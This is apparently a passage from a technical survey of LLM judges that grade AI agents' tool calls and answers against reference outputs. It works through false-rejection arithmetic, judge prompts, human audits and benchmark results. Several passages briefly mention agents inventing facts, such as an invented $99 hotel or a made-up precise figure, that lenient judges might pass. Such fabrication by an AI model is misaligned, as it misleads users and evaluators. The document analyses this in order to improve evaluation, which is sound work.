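Wrong argument values made up a large share of the errors for all four models that Zhong and colleagues analysed closely, including 78.8% of the errors for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o makes the final judgement on these values. The paper reports no comparison between GPT-4o's verdicts and human ones, so readers can't tell how many of the value errors were real.

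### How small error rates add up

Suppose an episode passes only if the checker accepts every call. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct call with probability f, and its errors are independent, it fails a fully correct episode of n calls with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 3% and n = 5, this is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

| False rejections per call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
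| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 3% | 9% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |

The rate f covers all correct calls, including those that exact matching accepts, so a judge can wrongly reject a noticeably larger share of the correct calls it sees. For example, if a third of correct calls reach the judge and it wrongly rejects 9% of them, f is 3%, as in the middle row of the table.

The checker wrongly fails longer tasks more often because each call is another chance for an error. ComplexFuncBench's tasks about attractions average 3.6 calls, and those that combine several kinds of travel booking average 6.0. If the checker rejects 3% of correct calls, it would fail about 10% of correct episodes in the first group and 17% in the second. A researcher might conclude that agents struggle to combine services when part of the gap in scores comes from the checker.

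The 14% estimate assumes that a judge's errors are independent, which is a strong assumption. A judge that rejects "NYC" once will probably reject it again later in the same episode, and an episode can only fail once. At 3% per call, the share of correct five-call episodes with a false rejection could be anywhere from 3%, if the errors all fall in the same episodes, to 15%, if no two do. The agents' own errors cluster heavily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 79.3% of its calls correctly and completed 61.0% of the tasks, but would have completed only about 31% if its errors were independent. ComplexEval also allows retries, so some episodes succeed despite a rejected call. 14% is therefore a reasonable planning figure for a checker that allows no retries, but it isn't a measurement of any benchmark.

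A judge passes an episode with several wrong calls only if it accepts all of them, so each additional wrong call makes a false pass less likely. If the judge accepts a quarter of wrong calls, independently, it passes at most 25% of episodes with one wrong call and about 6% of those with two. Requiring every call to pass therefore limits the harm from a lenient judge, but it also makes a strict judge reject many more correct episodes. This is a reason to measure false acceptances and false rejections separately before choosing a judge for long episodes.

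### What evaluators tell the judge

Zhong and colleagues give GPT-4o five rules for comparing a predicted call with a reference call, each describing a difference it should accept. A value can be in another language or take another form with the same meaning. A place can appear with or without its country. Arguments can come in a different order, and a call can leave out an argument set to its default value. No rule describes a difference that should fail, so the prompt probably biases the judge towards acceptance.

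Two of the rules are also risky as written. The example for argument order is that `add(1, 2)` and `add(2, 1)` are equivalent, which is true only because addition gives the same sum either way. Swapping the two cities in a flight search reverses the trip. The country rule would make "Sydney" equivalent to "Sydney, Canada". In the benchmark's annotation example, a search for Sydney returned airports in both Australia and Nova Scotia, and the annotators had to delete the Canadian one.

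*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) requires its judge to follow the reference more closely. It is a Chinese benchmark of 3,000 requests and 63 tools, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The procedure first matches tools by exact name and sets aside any pair in which either call has no arguments. The judge then compares the arguments in the remaining pairs, using the user's request only to interpret them. It must not add requirements that the reference lacks or pass a call just because the call looks plausible.

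This judge accepts aliases, different formats and equivalent numbers, but it never accepts a range with different start and end dates when the reference has a single date. That rule may affect the scores a good deal, because wrong times were the most common argument error for all five models tested, occurring in 8% to 10% of the requests that needed a tool. Xu and colleagues don't separate ranges from simply wrong dates in that count. The strict rule makes sense for a booking, but a search over a range that includes the right day may still give the user everything they asked for, along with some results they can ignore.

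In *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of spoken requests in English and six Indian languages, the judge is much less bound by the reference. Programs check the tool's name and the structure of the call. GPT-4o-mini then receives the request, one call from the agent and a reference that is "for guidance only". It passes the call if every argument value is sensible. For example, it accepted "paneer dish" where the reference had "paneer", but rejected a search that gave the state of Maharashtra as the city when the user had asked about Mumbai.

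Treating the reference as guidance helps when the reference is too vague. Two annotators checked 507 of the benchmark's references and approved 496. Most of the other 11 had the wrong level of precision, such as "Chennai" where the request called for Velachery, a neighbourhood of that city. A judge that had to follow the reference strictly might fail an agent for being more precise than the reference.

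Jain and colleagues have the judge check only the values that the agent supplied. If a user wants a room for two adults and the agent omits `adults`, the tool books for one. The call passes the structural check because the argument is optional. The city and date are sensible, so a judge that follows its instructions literally would also pass the call.

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs seven agent benchmarks, including BFCL, in one common set-up. For some BFCL tasks, a model judge imitates a checking program by finding the agent's calls in a record of the whole run and applying the leaderboard's rules to them. Under the prompt for live tasks with parallel calls, the judge must fail any argument that is not in the reference, and usually a missing one. It must ignore differences in spacing, in capital letters outside ID codes, and between the number 100 and the text "100".

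A second prompt in the same framework, for single-turn tasks, is looser and lets the agent omit optional arguments that aren't critical. One prompt requires the number of calls to match exactly, while another generally ignores an exact duplicate unless the task implies repetition. Ignoring duplicates is sensible for a hotel search, but a judge that did so would also pass an agent that booked the same room twice.

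These differences make it hard to compare UniACE's scores with the official ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 85.8% on BFCL's non-live single-turn tasks in the original benchmark and 69.7% in UniACE. Its score on the live single-turn tasks rose from 77.9% to 80.6%. Zhu and colleagues attribute such changes to the shared set-up in which the agents run. If a model also replaced BFCL's program as the grader, as their prompts suggest, some of the change may come from the grading.

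### One search under five prompts

The New York search shows how much these instructions matter. The first two columns of the table cover the two differences between the agent's call and the reference. The third covers a variant in which the agent also writes `nights: 1`, the default value, which the reference leaves out. The entries follow from the written instructions, which a real model might not obey.

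| Prompt | "NYC" for "New York" | Omits `adults: 1` | Adds `nights: 1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | accept | accept | accept |
| Xu and colleagues | accept | unclear | unclear |
| Jain and colleagues | accept | accept | accept |
| Zhu and colleagues, live parallel | reject | usually reject | reject |
| Zhu and colleagues, single turn | unclear | accept | accept |

Which verdicts are correct depends on how the tool and server behave, and no prompt can settle that. If the tool recognizes "NYC" and the server applies its defaults, all three variants are correct, and the judge wrongly rejects all three under the strict prompt. If the tool matches city names literally, the "NYC" search fails, and the judge is wrong under the prompts that lead it to accept that call.

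A judge could use the schema to decide the other two columns. Zhong and colleagues give their judge the schema, so it can look up a default. Xu and colleagues list only the two sets of calls and the request as the judge's inputs. Their judge can guess that a hotel search is for one adult unless the call specifies otherwise, but it can't check.

A good prompt probably needs different standards for different arguments, as in one of UniACE's prompts, which covers searches of an agent's stored memories. The search text only has to keep the reference's meaning, so "places to eat in Paris, France" matches "restaurants in Paris", but "fruit apple" doesn't match "apple stock". Filters have to match exactly, including their names and operators. For the hotel search, an evaluator could allow other names for a city but require the exact date. The prompt could also tell the judge to reject a call that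 omits an argument if the default differs from the reference value.

### What human reviewers confirmed

Xu and colleagues had three people review 300 of their judge's verdicts, sampled by category. The table shows how often each reviewer confirmed the judge's label.

| Judge's label | Cases | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Missed call | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
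| Spurious call | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong arguments | 100 | 93% | 92% | 88% |
| All | 300 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 94.3% |

The overall agreement of 94% to 97% overstates how well the judge does on cases that need a language model. A third of the sample consists of missed and spurious calls, which a program can detect by comparing tool names. On the other 200 cases, agreement is between 91.5% and 95.5%.

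These rates are also shares of the judge's verdicts, not its sensitivity and specificity, but Claude Opus 4.6's results allow a rough conversion. For every 1,000 requests that needed a tool, the judge passed 676 and failed 184 for wrong arguments. If Reviewer 1's rates apply, 34 of the passed requests had wrong arguments and 13 of the failed ones had correct arguments. That makes about 655 requests with correct arguments, of which the judge failed 2%, and 205 with wrong arguments, of which it passed 17%.

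The same calculation with the other reviewers' rates gives false rejections of 2% to 3% and false acceptances of 4% to 17%. This assumes that the audit's rates hold for this one model, and that a reviewer who did not confirm a label thought the opposite verdict was right. The false acceptance rate varies widely because it depends on whether a reviewer objected to one or five of the 100 passes. A judge whose passes are 95% reliable may still accept about one in six calls with wrong arguments, since correct calls are much more common.

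The reviewers saw the judge's label and checked whether it fitted the reference, rather than labelling the calls blind. People tend to go along with a plausible answer, so the true disagreement is probably higher than the review found. The reviewers also took the reference as correct, so their check can't reveal a call that served the user well but differed from a faulty reference.

Jain and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with those of two annotators on about 400 responses. The judge agreed with the human majority on 92.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.80, while the annotators agreed with each other on 96.8%, with a kappa of 0.91. The judge therefore disagreed with the human majority more than twice as often as the annotators disagreed with each other, though Jain and colleagues call the two levels of agreement comparable. They don't report how many of the judge's errors were false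 acceptances, the kind of error their lenient instructions make most likely.

Zhu and colleagues report a much higher kappa, 0.95, between Gemini 3 Flash and human labels on 300 runs. The kappa between the two annotators was 0.97. But the runs come from a mix of benchmarks covering web searches, puzzles and negotiations as well as tool calls. Checking whether a final answer names the right person is often easier than deciding whether an omitted argument matters, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge compares calls.

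### When the argument is SQL or code

An argument that contains code makes the comparison harder, since a judge has to work out what the code would do. The commonest case is SQL, the language for querying databases. Suppose the agent can query the hotel table directly, and the user wants hotels in New York under $200:

```sql
-- Reference
SELECT name FROM hotels WHERE city = 'New York' AND price_usd < 200;

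-- Agent
SELECT name FROM hotels WHERE price_usd < 200 AND city = 'New York';
```

The two queries select the same hotels from any database, but a judge following one of Zhu and colleagues' prompts would fail the agent. When the reference for a database task is an SQL statement, the prompt requires a successful call with exactly the same SQL, apart from small differences in capitals and spacing. A program that compares the two strings would apply that rule better than a language model, which costs money, can make mistakes, and is worth using only when the comparison needs flexibility.

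A more lenient judge would accept this pair, but it may also accept queries that only look alike. Suppose the user asks how many hotels New York has:

```sql
-- Reference
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM hotels WHERE city = 'New York';

-- Agent
SELECT COUNT(price_usd) FROM hotels WHERE city = 'New York';
```

The first query counts every hotel in the city, while the second leaves out hotels with no recorded price. A judge has to apply this SQL rule for missing values and also determine whether the price column can be empty, which it can't do from the query alone.

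Duplicates and ties can also complicate the comparison. A query that joins the hotel table to the bookings table can list the same hotel once for every booking, while the reference lists it only once. If two hotels tie for the lowest price, a query for the single cheapest hotel can return either one, so even two runs of the same query may return different hotels.

Running both queries on a copy of the database is usually a better first test than asking a judge to simulate them, but it can miss errors. If every hotel in the copy has a price, both queries return the same count and the faulty one passes. The evaluator can add hotels with missing prices, duplicate rows and tied prices, and run the queries again. If the results differ on any version of the database, the queries aren't equivalent in every state, but matching results on all of them don't prove equivalence.

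The user's request may need less than that. If the user only wants today's count, and every hotel has a price today, the agent's answer is right. An evaluator who only cares about this answer can accept it, but one who is testing whether the agent writes reliable queries should not. The evaluator has to choose between these standards before writing the prompt, because a judge told only to look for "equivalent" queries may switch between them from case to case.

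If the predicted and reference statements change data, each needs to run on its own copy of the database, as with any other write call. A Python script can print the right list of hotels and also delete a file or send a message. Comparing printed output misses these effects, but a sandbox that records file changes and network requests catches them.

A judge is still useful after the code has run. The agent's query might return the hotels' prices as well as their names, or write "$189" where the reference has 189. A strict comparison of results would reject either answer. A judge can read the request and both results, then decide whether the difference matters to the user. This is easier than predicting what either query would have returned.

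## How a judge compares an output with a reference output

An output can be the raw result a tool returns to the agent or the final answer the agent writes for the user. A raw result is usually JSON, can run to thousands of lines, and may be used in several later steps. A final answer is a few sentences long and has to resolve the user's question. "The same information" therefore means something different for each.

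### Raw tool results

Suppose the reference search and the agent's search run seven seconds apart. The first returns this:

```json
{"generated_at": "2027-03-01T09:00:00Z",
 "hotels": [
   {"hotel_id": "H204", "name": "Harbor House", "price": 189, "currency": "USD"},
   {"hotel_id": "H377", "name": "Parkside Inn", "price": 214, "currency": "USD"}
 ]}
```

The second returns this:

```json
{"hotels": [
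   {"name": "Parkside Inn", "hotel_id": "H377", "currency": "USD", "price": 214.00},
   {"name": "Harbor House", "hotel_id": "H204", "currency": "EUR", "price": 189}
 ],
 "generated_at": "2027-03-01T09:00:07Z"}
```

Nearly every line differs, but the only difference that matters is the price of Harbor House, which has changed from 189 dollars to 189 euros. The differences in timestamp, field order and extra zeros are harmless.

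Two raw results carry the same information if the agent could get every fact the task needs from either one. The order of the hotels doesn't matter here because each entry has its own price. It would matter if the tool sorted hotels by distance from the station without giving the distances.

A program can do most of this comparison. It parses both results, drops timestamps and request IDs, sorts the lists whose order has no meaning, and compares the remaining fields. Here it would report a single difference, the currency of H204, and a judge could then decide whether that matters for the request. An evaluator can find out which fields to drop by running the reference call twice and seeing what changes, although a live price may also change and shouldn't be dropped.

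Giving the judge both results in full is riskier because it has to notice three changed letters among many lines with unimportant changes. The studies below validated judges on final answers, so they offer little evidence on how well a model compares long raw results unaided.

### Final answers

A final answer leaves out most of what the tools returned. Two answers carry the same information if the user would learn the same thing from each about what they asked, including any conditions. Suppose the user wants the cheapest cancellable room in New York on 12 March, and the reference answer is "Harbor House, $189 for 12 March, with free cancellation until 10 March."

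An agent could put the price first and write "the 10th" and still give an equivalent answer. If it writes "Harbor House, $189 for 12 March, with free cancellation", it repeats most of the reference but omits the cancellation deadline. A user who relies on this answer and cancels on 11 March may have to pay for the night.

For this reason, counting shared words is a poor test of equivalence. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer questions about long logs of agents' actions and tool outputs. It reports an LLM judge's verdicts alongside F1, which for open-ended answers usually measures word overlap with the reference. The judge accepted 67.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers and 46.4% of those from Qwen2.5-14B-1M, a much weaker model, yet Qwen's F1 was slightly higher (0.36 against 0.35).

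### A yes or no against a reference answer

The judge in that benchmark, Qwen3-32B, receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It must consider factual correctness, completeness and relevance, and reply with only "yes" or "no". It should probably fail the hotel answer that omits the deadline, but the prompt doesn't define how complete an answer has to be.

Zhao and colleagues checked the judge on 300 of GPT-5.2's answers, 50 from each of six kinds of task. At least two people labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

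| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, according to humans | 190 | 15 | 205 |
| Wrong, according to humans | 7 | 88 | 95 |
| Total | 197 | 103 | 300 |

The judge agreed with the humans on 278 answers (92.67%), for a kappa of 0.83. Its sensitivity (92.7%) and specificity (92.6%) were almost equal, so it was not noticeably strict or lenient. Because the sample had only 95 wrong answers, the true rate of false acceptance could be from about 4% to 14%.

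All 300 answers came from one strong model, while many of the memory systems in the benchmark score below 35%. At the same error rates, a system that was right 20% of the time would score about 24%. The error rates might also differ for a weaker system, whose mistakes may be cruder and easier to spot.

Four other models judged the same sample. Their agreement with Qwen3-32B ranged from 84.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 92.8% for GPT-5.4. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of judge doesn't affect how systems rank. But the sample contains answers from only one model, so it can't show whether another judge would rank several systems differently.

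### Three ratings and two prompt orders

A yes-or-no judge can't rate an answer as partly correct, so it has to give the same verdict to an answer that omits a deadline as to one that names the wrong hotel. Ragas, an open-source library for evaluating LLM applications, has a metric with three ratings, including one for partial matches. According to Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* page, an answer gets 0 if it is inaccurate or addresses a different question, 2 if it partly matches the reference, and 4 if it matches exactly.

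The metric uses two prompts that present the answer and the reference in different orders, because a judge may treat a text differently depending on where it appears. The score divides each rating by 4 and averages the two:

score = ½ × (S₁/4 + S₂/4)

If the judge gives the hotel answer a 4 under one prompt and a 2 under the other, the score is ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75. An average of 0.5 is harder to interpret because it can come from two ratings of 2, which suggest a partly correct answer, or from a 4 and a 0, which contradict each other. An evaluator should therefore store both ratings and review the cases where they differ.

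*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) used this metric to test 54 models as judges. The test set had 1,994 answers from six question-answering datasets. Three people scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against the same reference the judges saw.

A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 models reached it. But a judge that always scored 0.3 too low would correlate perfectly with the humans and still be wrong every time. For the second test, Han and colleagues averaged the judge's kappa with each of the three people and compared it with the people's agreement among themselves:

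z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the human kappas. The paper calls a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Correlation | Kappa | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.90 | human-like |
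| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.868 | 0.798 | 0.61 | human-like |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.846 | 0.780 | −0.04 | human-like |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 | −0.44 | human-like |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | failed |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.809 | 0.720 | −1.85 | failed |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.804 | 0.709 | −2.16 | failed |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.020 | 0.005 | −54.74 | failed |

Twenty-three judges were human-like, 4 were super-consistent and 27 failed one or both tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the judges in ComplexFuncBench and VoiceAgentBench, passed the correlation test but failed the kappa test. They graded answers here, not tool calls, but the result is a reason to check either model before relying on it.

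The kappas are a better guide than the labels. Three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers. The published z-scores also don't follow from the formula. The people's average kappa with each other was 0.801, so Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.798, should have a slightly negative z, but its published z is 0.61. Han and colleagues describe a human average that changes with the judge in the group, so they probably included each person's agreement with the judge, which would lower the average the judge is compared with. Only five of the 54 judges reached the people's average of 0.801.

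The super-consistent judges may be more reliable than people, or they may just ignore subtleties that people disagree about. A high kappa doesn't show which is true, because a judge that always gave the majority's score would also agree with each person more than the people agree with each other.

### Checking a reference claim by claim

Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, break each reference answer into separate claims. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers, with 4.7 claims per task on average. The hotel reference might become four claims:

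1. The hotel is Harbor House.
2. The room costs $189.
3. The room is free on 12 March.
4. Free cancellation ends on 10 March.

The judge runs once per claim. It reads the claim and the agent's final answer, and returns "fulfilled" (1), "partially fulfilled" (0.5) or "not fulfilled" (0). The average score across the claims is the task's coverage, and the task passes at 0.75 or above. If the judge gives the answer without the deadline half credit on the fourth claim and full credit on the other three, coverage is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875, so the task passes.

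That answer passes, and so does one with the wrong deadline, which scores exactly 0.75. All claims count equally, so an answer to any task with at least four claims can get one completely wrong and still pass. For a booking assistant, it would be safer to mark some claims as essential and fail any answer that misses one.

The score also depends on how the author splits the reference into claims. In a published example, the user wants the abstract of a paper on advertising, plus the date and locality of the company's most engaging campaign. Two of the five claims concern the paper and three concern the campaigns. GLM 4.5 found the paper but not the campaign data, so its coverage was 0.4 and it failed. If the author had put the paper's title and abstract in one claim, the same answer would have scored 0.25.

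Bandi and colleagues report that model rankings are largely stable across thresholds, but raising the pass mark from 0.75 to 0.90 reverses the order of two models with similar pass rates. GPT-5.4's pass rate falls from 70.6% to 48.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's falls from 69.5% to 55.0%.

The judge's prompt tells it to accept numbers within 5% of the claim and percentages within one point, so $198 would pass for a $189 room. In the advertising task, three campaigns tie at an engagement rate of 15%, and an answer of 14.5% would be within the tolerance even though a campaign at 14.5% wouldn't be part of the tie. The prompt makes an exception where precision is critical, but the judge has to work out when that is. Whoever writes a claim usually knows how precise the answer must be and could include the tolerance in the claim.

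The judge also looks only for what the answer should contain. An agent could report Harbor House correctly, add an invented hotel at $99, and still satisfy all four claims. To catch invented facts, an evaluator needs a separate check of the answer's statements against the tool results.

Three people rated each claim for 100 randomly chosen tasks to validate the judge, which was Gemini 2.5 Pro at the time. The judge matched the majority 78% of the time, which Bandi and colleagues call substantial. This is well below the yes-or-no judge's 92.67%, but the comparison is unfair because three labels leave more room to disagree than two. Some errors on claims also won't change the task's verdict, and the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues found fewer disagreements on whole tasks than on claims.

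Bandi and colleagues later compared three newer judges on answers from 20 models. The average pass rate was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. All three judges put the same model first, but Claude Opus 4.7 came second, fifth or third, depending on the judge.

Scores from different dates are even harder to compare. In April 2026 Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, upgraded the judge, added retries after temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate rose from 62.3% to 69.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 54.1% to 70.3%. Scale made all these changes at once, so the new scores don't show how much of the rise came from the judge.

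### Judging the result and ignoring the calls

*MCP-AgentBench*, by Guo, Xu and colleagues, has no reference calls, because an agent can often solve a task in several ways. The benchmark has 600 requests and 33 servers. The judge, o3-mini, receives the request, a reference answer and the agent's final answer, and returns pass or fail. An agent isn't penalized for a bad call that it later corrects.

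Under its instructions, the judge should put the user's core need ahead of exhaustive detail and ignore formatting and length. The hotel answer without the deadline might therefore pass here but fail under Zhao and colleagues' prompt, which lists completeness as a criterion. It should pass unless the deadline is part of what the user needs, which an evaluator can specify in the prompt or the reference.

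Since the judge doesn't see the tool calls, it treats specific outside data in an answer as evidence that the agent used a tool. This catches an agent that replies vaguely from memory, but it is less useful against one that makes up a precise figure, unless the figure contradicts the reference.

To check the judge, three experts labelled 60 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten from each of the benchmark's six categories. The experts were unanimous on 52, and the judge agreed with the majority on 55 (91.67%), with a kappa of 0.734. With so few answers, the judge's true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 96%.

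The sample may also not represent the full benchmark. With 91.67% agreement, a kappa of 0.734 implies that about four-fifths of the verdicts fell into one class, either pass or fail. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only about half of the full benchmark (53.0% or 48.7%, depending on how it called the tools). Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference, so their check is weaker evidence than the one with 300 answers.

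### References that go stale

A reference answer can become wrong when the tool returns live data. If the reference gives Harbor House's price as $189 and the price rises to $205, an agent that reports the new price may fail, while one that repeats the old price from a cache passes. Guo and colleagues record the answers to time-sensitive requests on the day of annotation, so those references can go out of date.

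A judge told to allow for price changes still can't distinguish a current price from an invented one if it is given only the request and the two answers. It would also need either the result that the tool returned to the agent or a reference that is current on the day of the test.

One remedy is to freeze the data. ComplexFuncBench's stored responses make runs repeatable, but the evaluator has nothing to return for a valid call that nobody recorded. Scale AI instead fills the databases, documents and files behind its stateful tools with fixed data, so an agent can query them in any way. Task authors also choose questions whose answers shouldn't change, such as Microsoft's share price when it went public in 1986.

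Other servers in the same benchmark still call live services. Bandi and colleagues fix the version of each server's software, but companies can still change their data or usage limits. They warn that a few tasks may become impossible or trivially easy over time. They also leave out all tasks that write data, partly to protect the live services.

Simulated tools give the evaluator control over both the software and the data. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026), which studies how the level of detail in a tool's interface affects agents, uses mock servers and checks each run against a reference state and output. But a simulator may differ from the real service. If the mock hotel search recognizes "NYC" and the real one doesn't, the reference output will stay the same across runs but won't match the real service's output.

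A benchmark can also work without a stored output. For tasks on live servers, *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) specifies which tools must succeed, sometimes with conditions on their arguments, and lists actions that the agent must not take. Several tools can satisfy the same requirement. The benchmark includes an optional LLM judge that decides whether two effects are equivalent, but it was turned off for every published result, so the scores don't show how well the judge works.

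The most direct remedy is to compute the reference during the test. In *LiveMCP-101* (2025), a reference agent follows a validated plan while the tested agent works on the same request, so a judge can compare two answers based on nearly the same data. If the price of Harbor House rises overnight, both agents should find the new price.

A price can still change in the seconds between the two searches, and the reference agent can misread a result or run into an error. An evaluator can reduce both risks by running the reference agent once before the tested agent and once after. If the two reference answers agree, the comparison is probably reliable. If they differ, the evaluator can repeat the task or leave it out, so the judge doesn't have to guess which price was right.

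## Measured error rates of judges on tool calls

Only a few studies measure how often judges err on tool calls. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) is the largest, with six judges grading the same calls with and without a reference. Earlier work mostly gave a single figure. For example, ToolLLM, an early benchmark that used ChatGPT as its judge, reported 87.1% agreement with people but did not break this down by difficulty or type of error.

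AgentJudgeBench gives far more detail, but it uses a rule-based checker instead of human labels. Its percentages therefore measure how closely a judge agrees with that checker, which is not quite the same as how often the judge is right.

### Four scores for each plan

The benchmark has 3,808 synthetic records from 15 business domains. Each record has a user's request, 8 to 19 available tools and a reference answer of two to five tool calls. The request comes in easy, medium and hard versions. The harder versions are less explicit but have the same reference answer.

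Five models, from the small SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, act as the agents. They plan all the calls in advance and never see a result. The judges are GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each judge gives a plan four scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the checker calculates its own versions as follows:

| Score | The checker's calculation |
|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 − (missing tools + extra tools) / expected tools, but never below 0 |
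| Parameter structure | Average over the agent's calls: 1 if the argument names match the reference, 0.5 if there are only extra names, 0 if a name is missing or the tool isn't in the reference |
| Sequence | Share of positions in the reference where the agent calls the same tool |
| Query coverage | Share of the expected tools that the agent calls |

In one hard request, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual for them. The reference checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, and combines the two results. Llama 3.3 70B planned the same three calls but put the amount first. The checker gives this plan 1 for tools, parameters and coverage, but 0.33 for sequence, because only the last call is in its expected position. The judge QwQ-32B gives the plan 1 on all four scores.

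### What the alignment figure measures

If the checker's score is p and the judge's is ℓ, the two match to the degree 1 − |p − ℓ|. Alignment is the average match over the four scores and all the records, as a percentage:

alignment = 100 × mean(1 − |p − ℓ|)

For the purchase, QwQ-32B's alignment is (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 1)/4, or 83.3%.

According to Verma and colleagues, a judge whose verdicts are independent of the checker's scores would get 50% in expectation, which is true if the judge picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its expected match is then ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever the agent's average score p is. But a judge that always answers 1 is also independent of the checker, and its alignment is p. On Llama 3.3 70B's plans for easy requests, that would be 96.1%, and only QwQ-32B with the reference scores higher, at 96.6%.

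This makes always scoring 1 a better baseline than 50%, especially as the judges are prompted to default to 1.0 unless they find a clear structural violation. A judge can reach 90% alignment while detecting very few of the errors.

### From easy requests to hard ones

For all 30 agent-judge pairs, alignment falls from easy to medium and from medium to hard, with or without the reference. The table averages the published results over the five agents and six judges and adds the always-1 baseline from the agents' own scores.

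| | Easy | Hard | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with the reference | 88.9% | 80.9% | 8.0 points |
| Judges without the reference | 90.5% | 78.6% | 11.9 points |
| A judge that always gives 1 | 88.9% | 75.5% | 13.5 points |

The fall is about 1.5 times as steep without the reference. Much of the fall probably comes from the agents making more mistakes on hard requests, so that a judge that rarely gives a score below 1 misses more of them. The reference helps judges notice some of these mistakes, which is why the fall is gentler in the first row.

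The hard requests may also have more than one good answer. Verma and colleagues had three models review 198 rewritten records, and in 23% of them at least one model doubted that the reference calls still fitted the hard request. All three models agreed that the hard version was harder than the medium one in 93.9% of cases, but they agreed that the medium version was harder than the easy one in only 58.1%.

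The paper's headline is that all six judges converge on 77% to 82% for hard requests without a reference, whatever their size. Its own results are more varied:

| Agent (hard requests) | Six judges with the reference | Six judges without it | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 73.4–77.8% | 69.0–73.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7–84.1% | 75.9–79.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.1–84.7% | 81.1–81.7% | 80.0% |
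| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2–87.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.6–81.4% | 78.4–81.2% | 72.9% |

Only the ranges for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 fall entirely within the band. The judges' results are close to each other for any one agent, but their level depends mostly on the agent. For three of the five agents, the results are within five points of the always-1 baseline, and on Llama 3.3 70B's plans the judges do no better than that baseline.

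Verma and colleagues call the band a structural ceiling caused mainly by the task's difficulty. They tested this by changing the judges' default score from 1.0 to 0.5. Alignment on hard requests rose by at most 1 point for the three strongest agents, but by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B. An evaluator who expects many bad calls should therefore not tell the judge to assume a call is good.

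### Judges that did worse with the reference

Giving judges a reference unexpectedly lowered the alignment of two of the strongest models. The figures below are averages over the four agents other than GPT-5.4, which is how the paper calculates its headline differences.

| Judge | With the reference | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 85.6% | +3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.6% | 85.6% | +3.0 |
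| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.8% | 85.6% | +0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.6% | 84.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 86.4% | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 86.1% | −3.9 |
| Always 1 | 84.2% | 84.2% | 0 |

When given the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the checker less than a judge that gives every plan full marks. Nearly all of the loss in agreement is in the sequence score, where Gemini's agreement drops from 80.4% to 64.2% and GPT-5.4's from 80.7% to 72.3%.

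Verma and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, saying that the two judges stick to the reference's order and mark down plans that do the same job in a different order. This explanation doesn't fit the measure, because the checker also marks those plans down, so anchoring should make the judges agree with it more.

The paper's case studies also show the opposite error, where the judge is too generous. In one, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the resulting shelf life. The agent never plans the shelf-life call, and the checker gives the sequence 0.67. Gemini gives it 1 with the reference, calling the order logical, and 0.5 without it. But Verma and colleagues chose their examples from 1,322 cases selected because the judge was too generous with the reference, so the examples can't show which error is more common.

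In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the reference with one from a different record whose calls had the same pattern of dependencies, and had two judges grade Llama 3.3 70B's plans again.

| Judge and requests | Correct reference | Wrong reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, easy | 96.6% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| QwQ-32B, medium | 92.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| QwQ-32B, hard | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.4% |
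| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easy | 90.7% | 92.5% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 86.4% | 86.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 78.9% | 78.9% | 84.6% |

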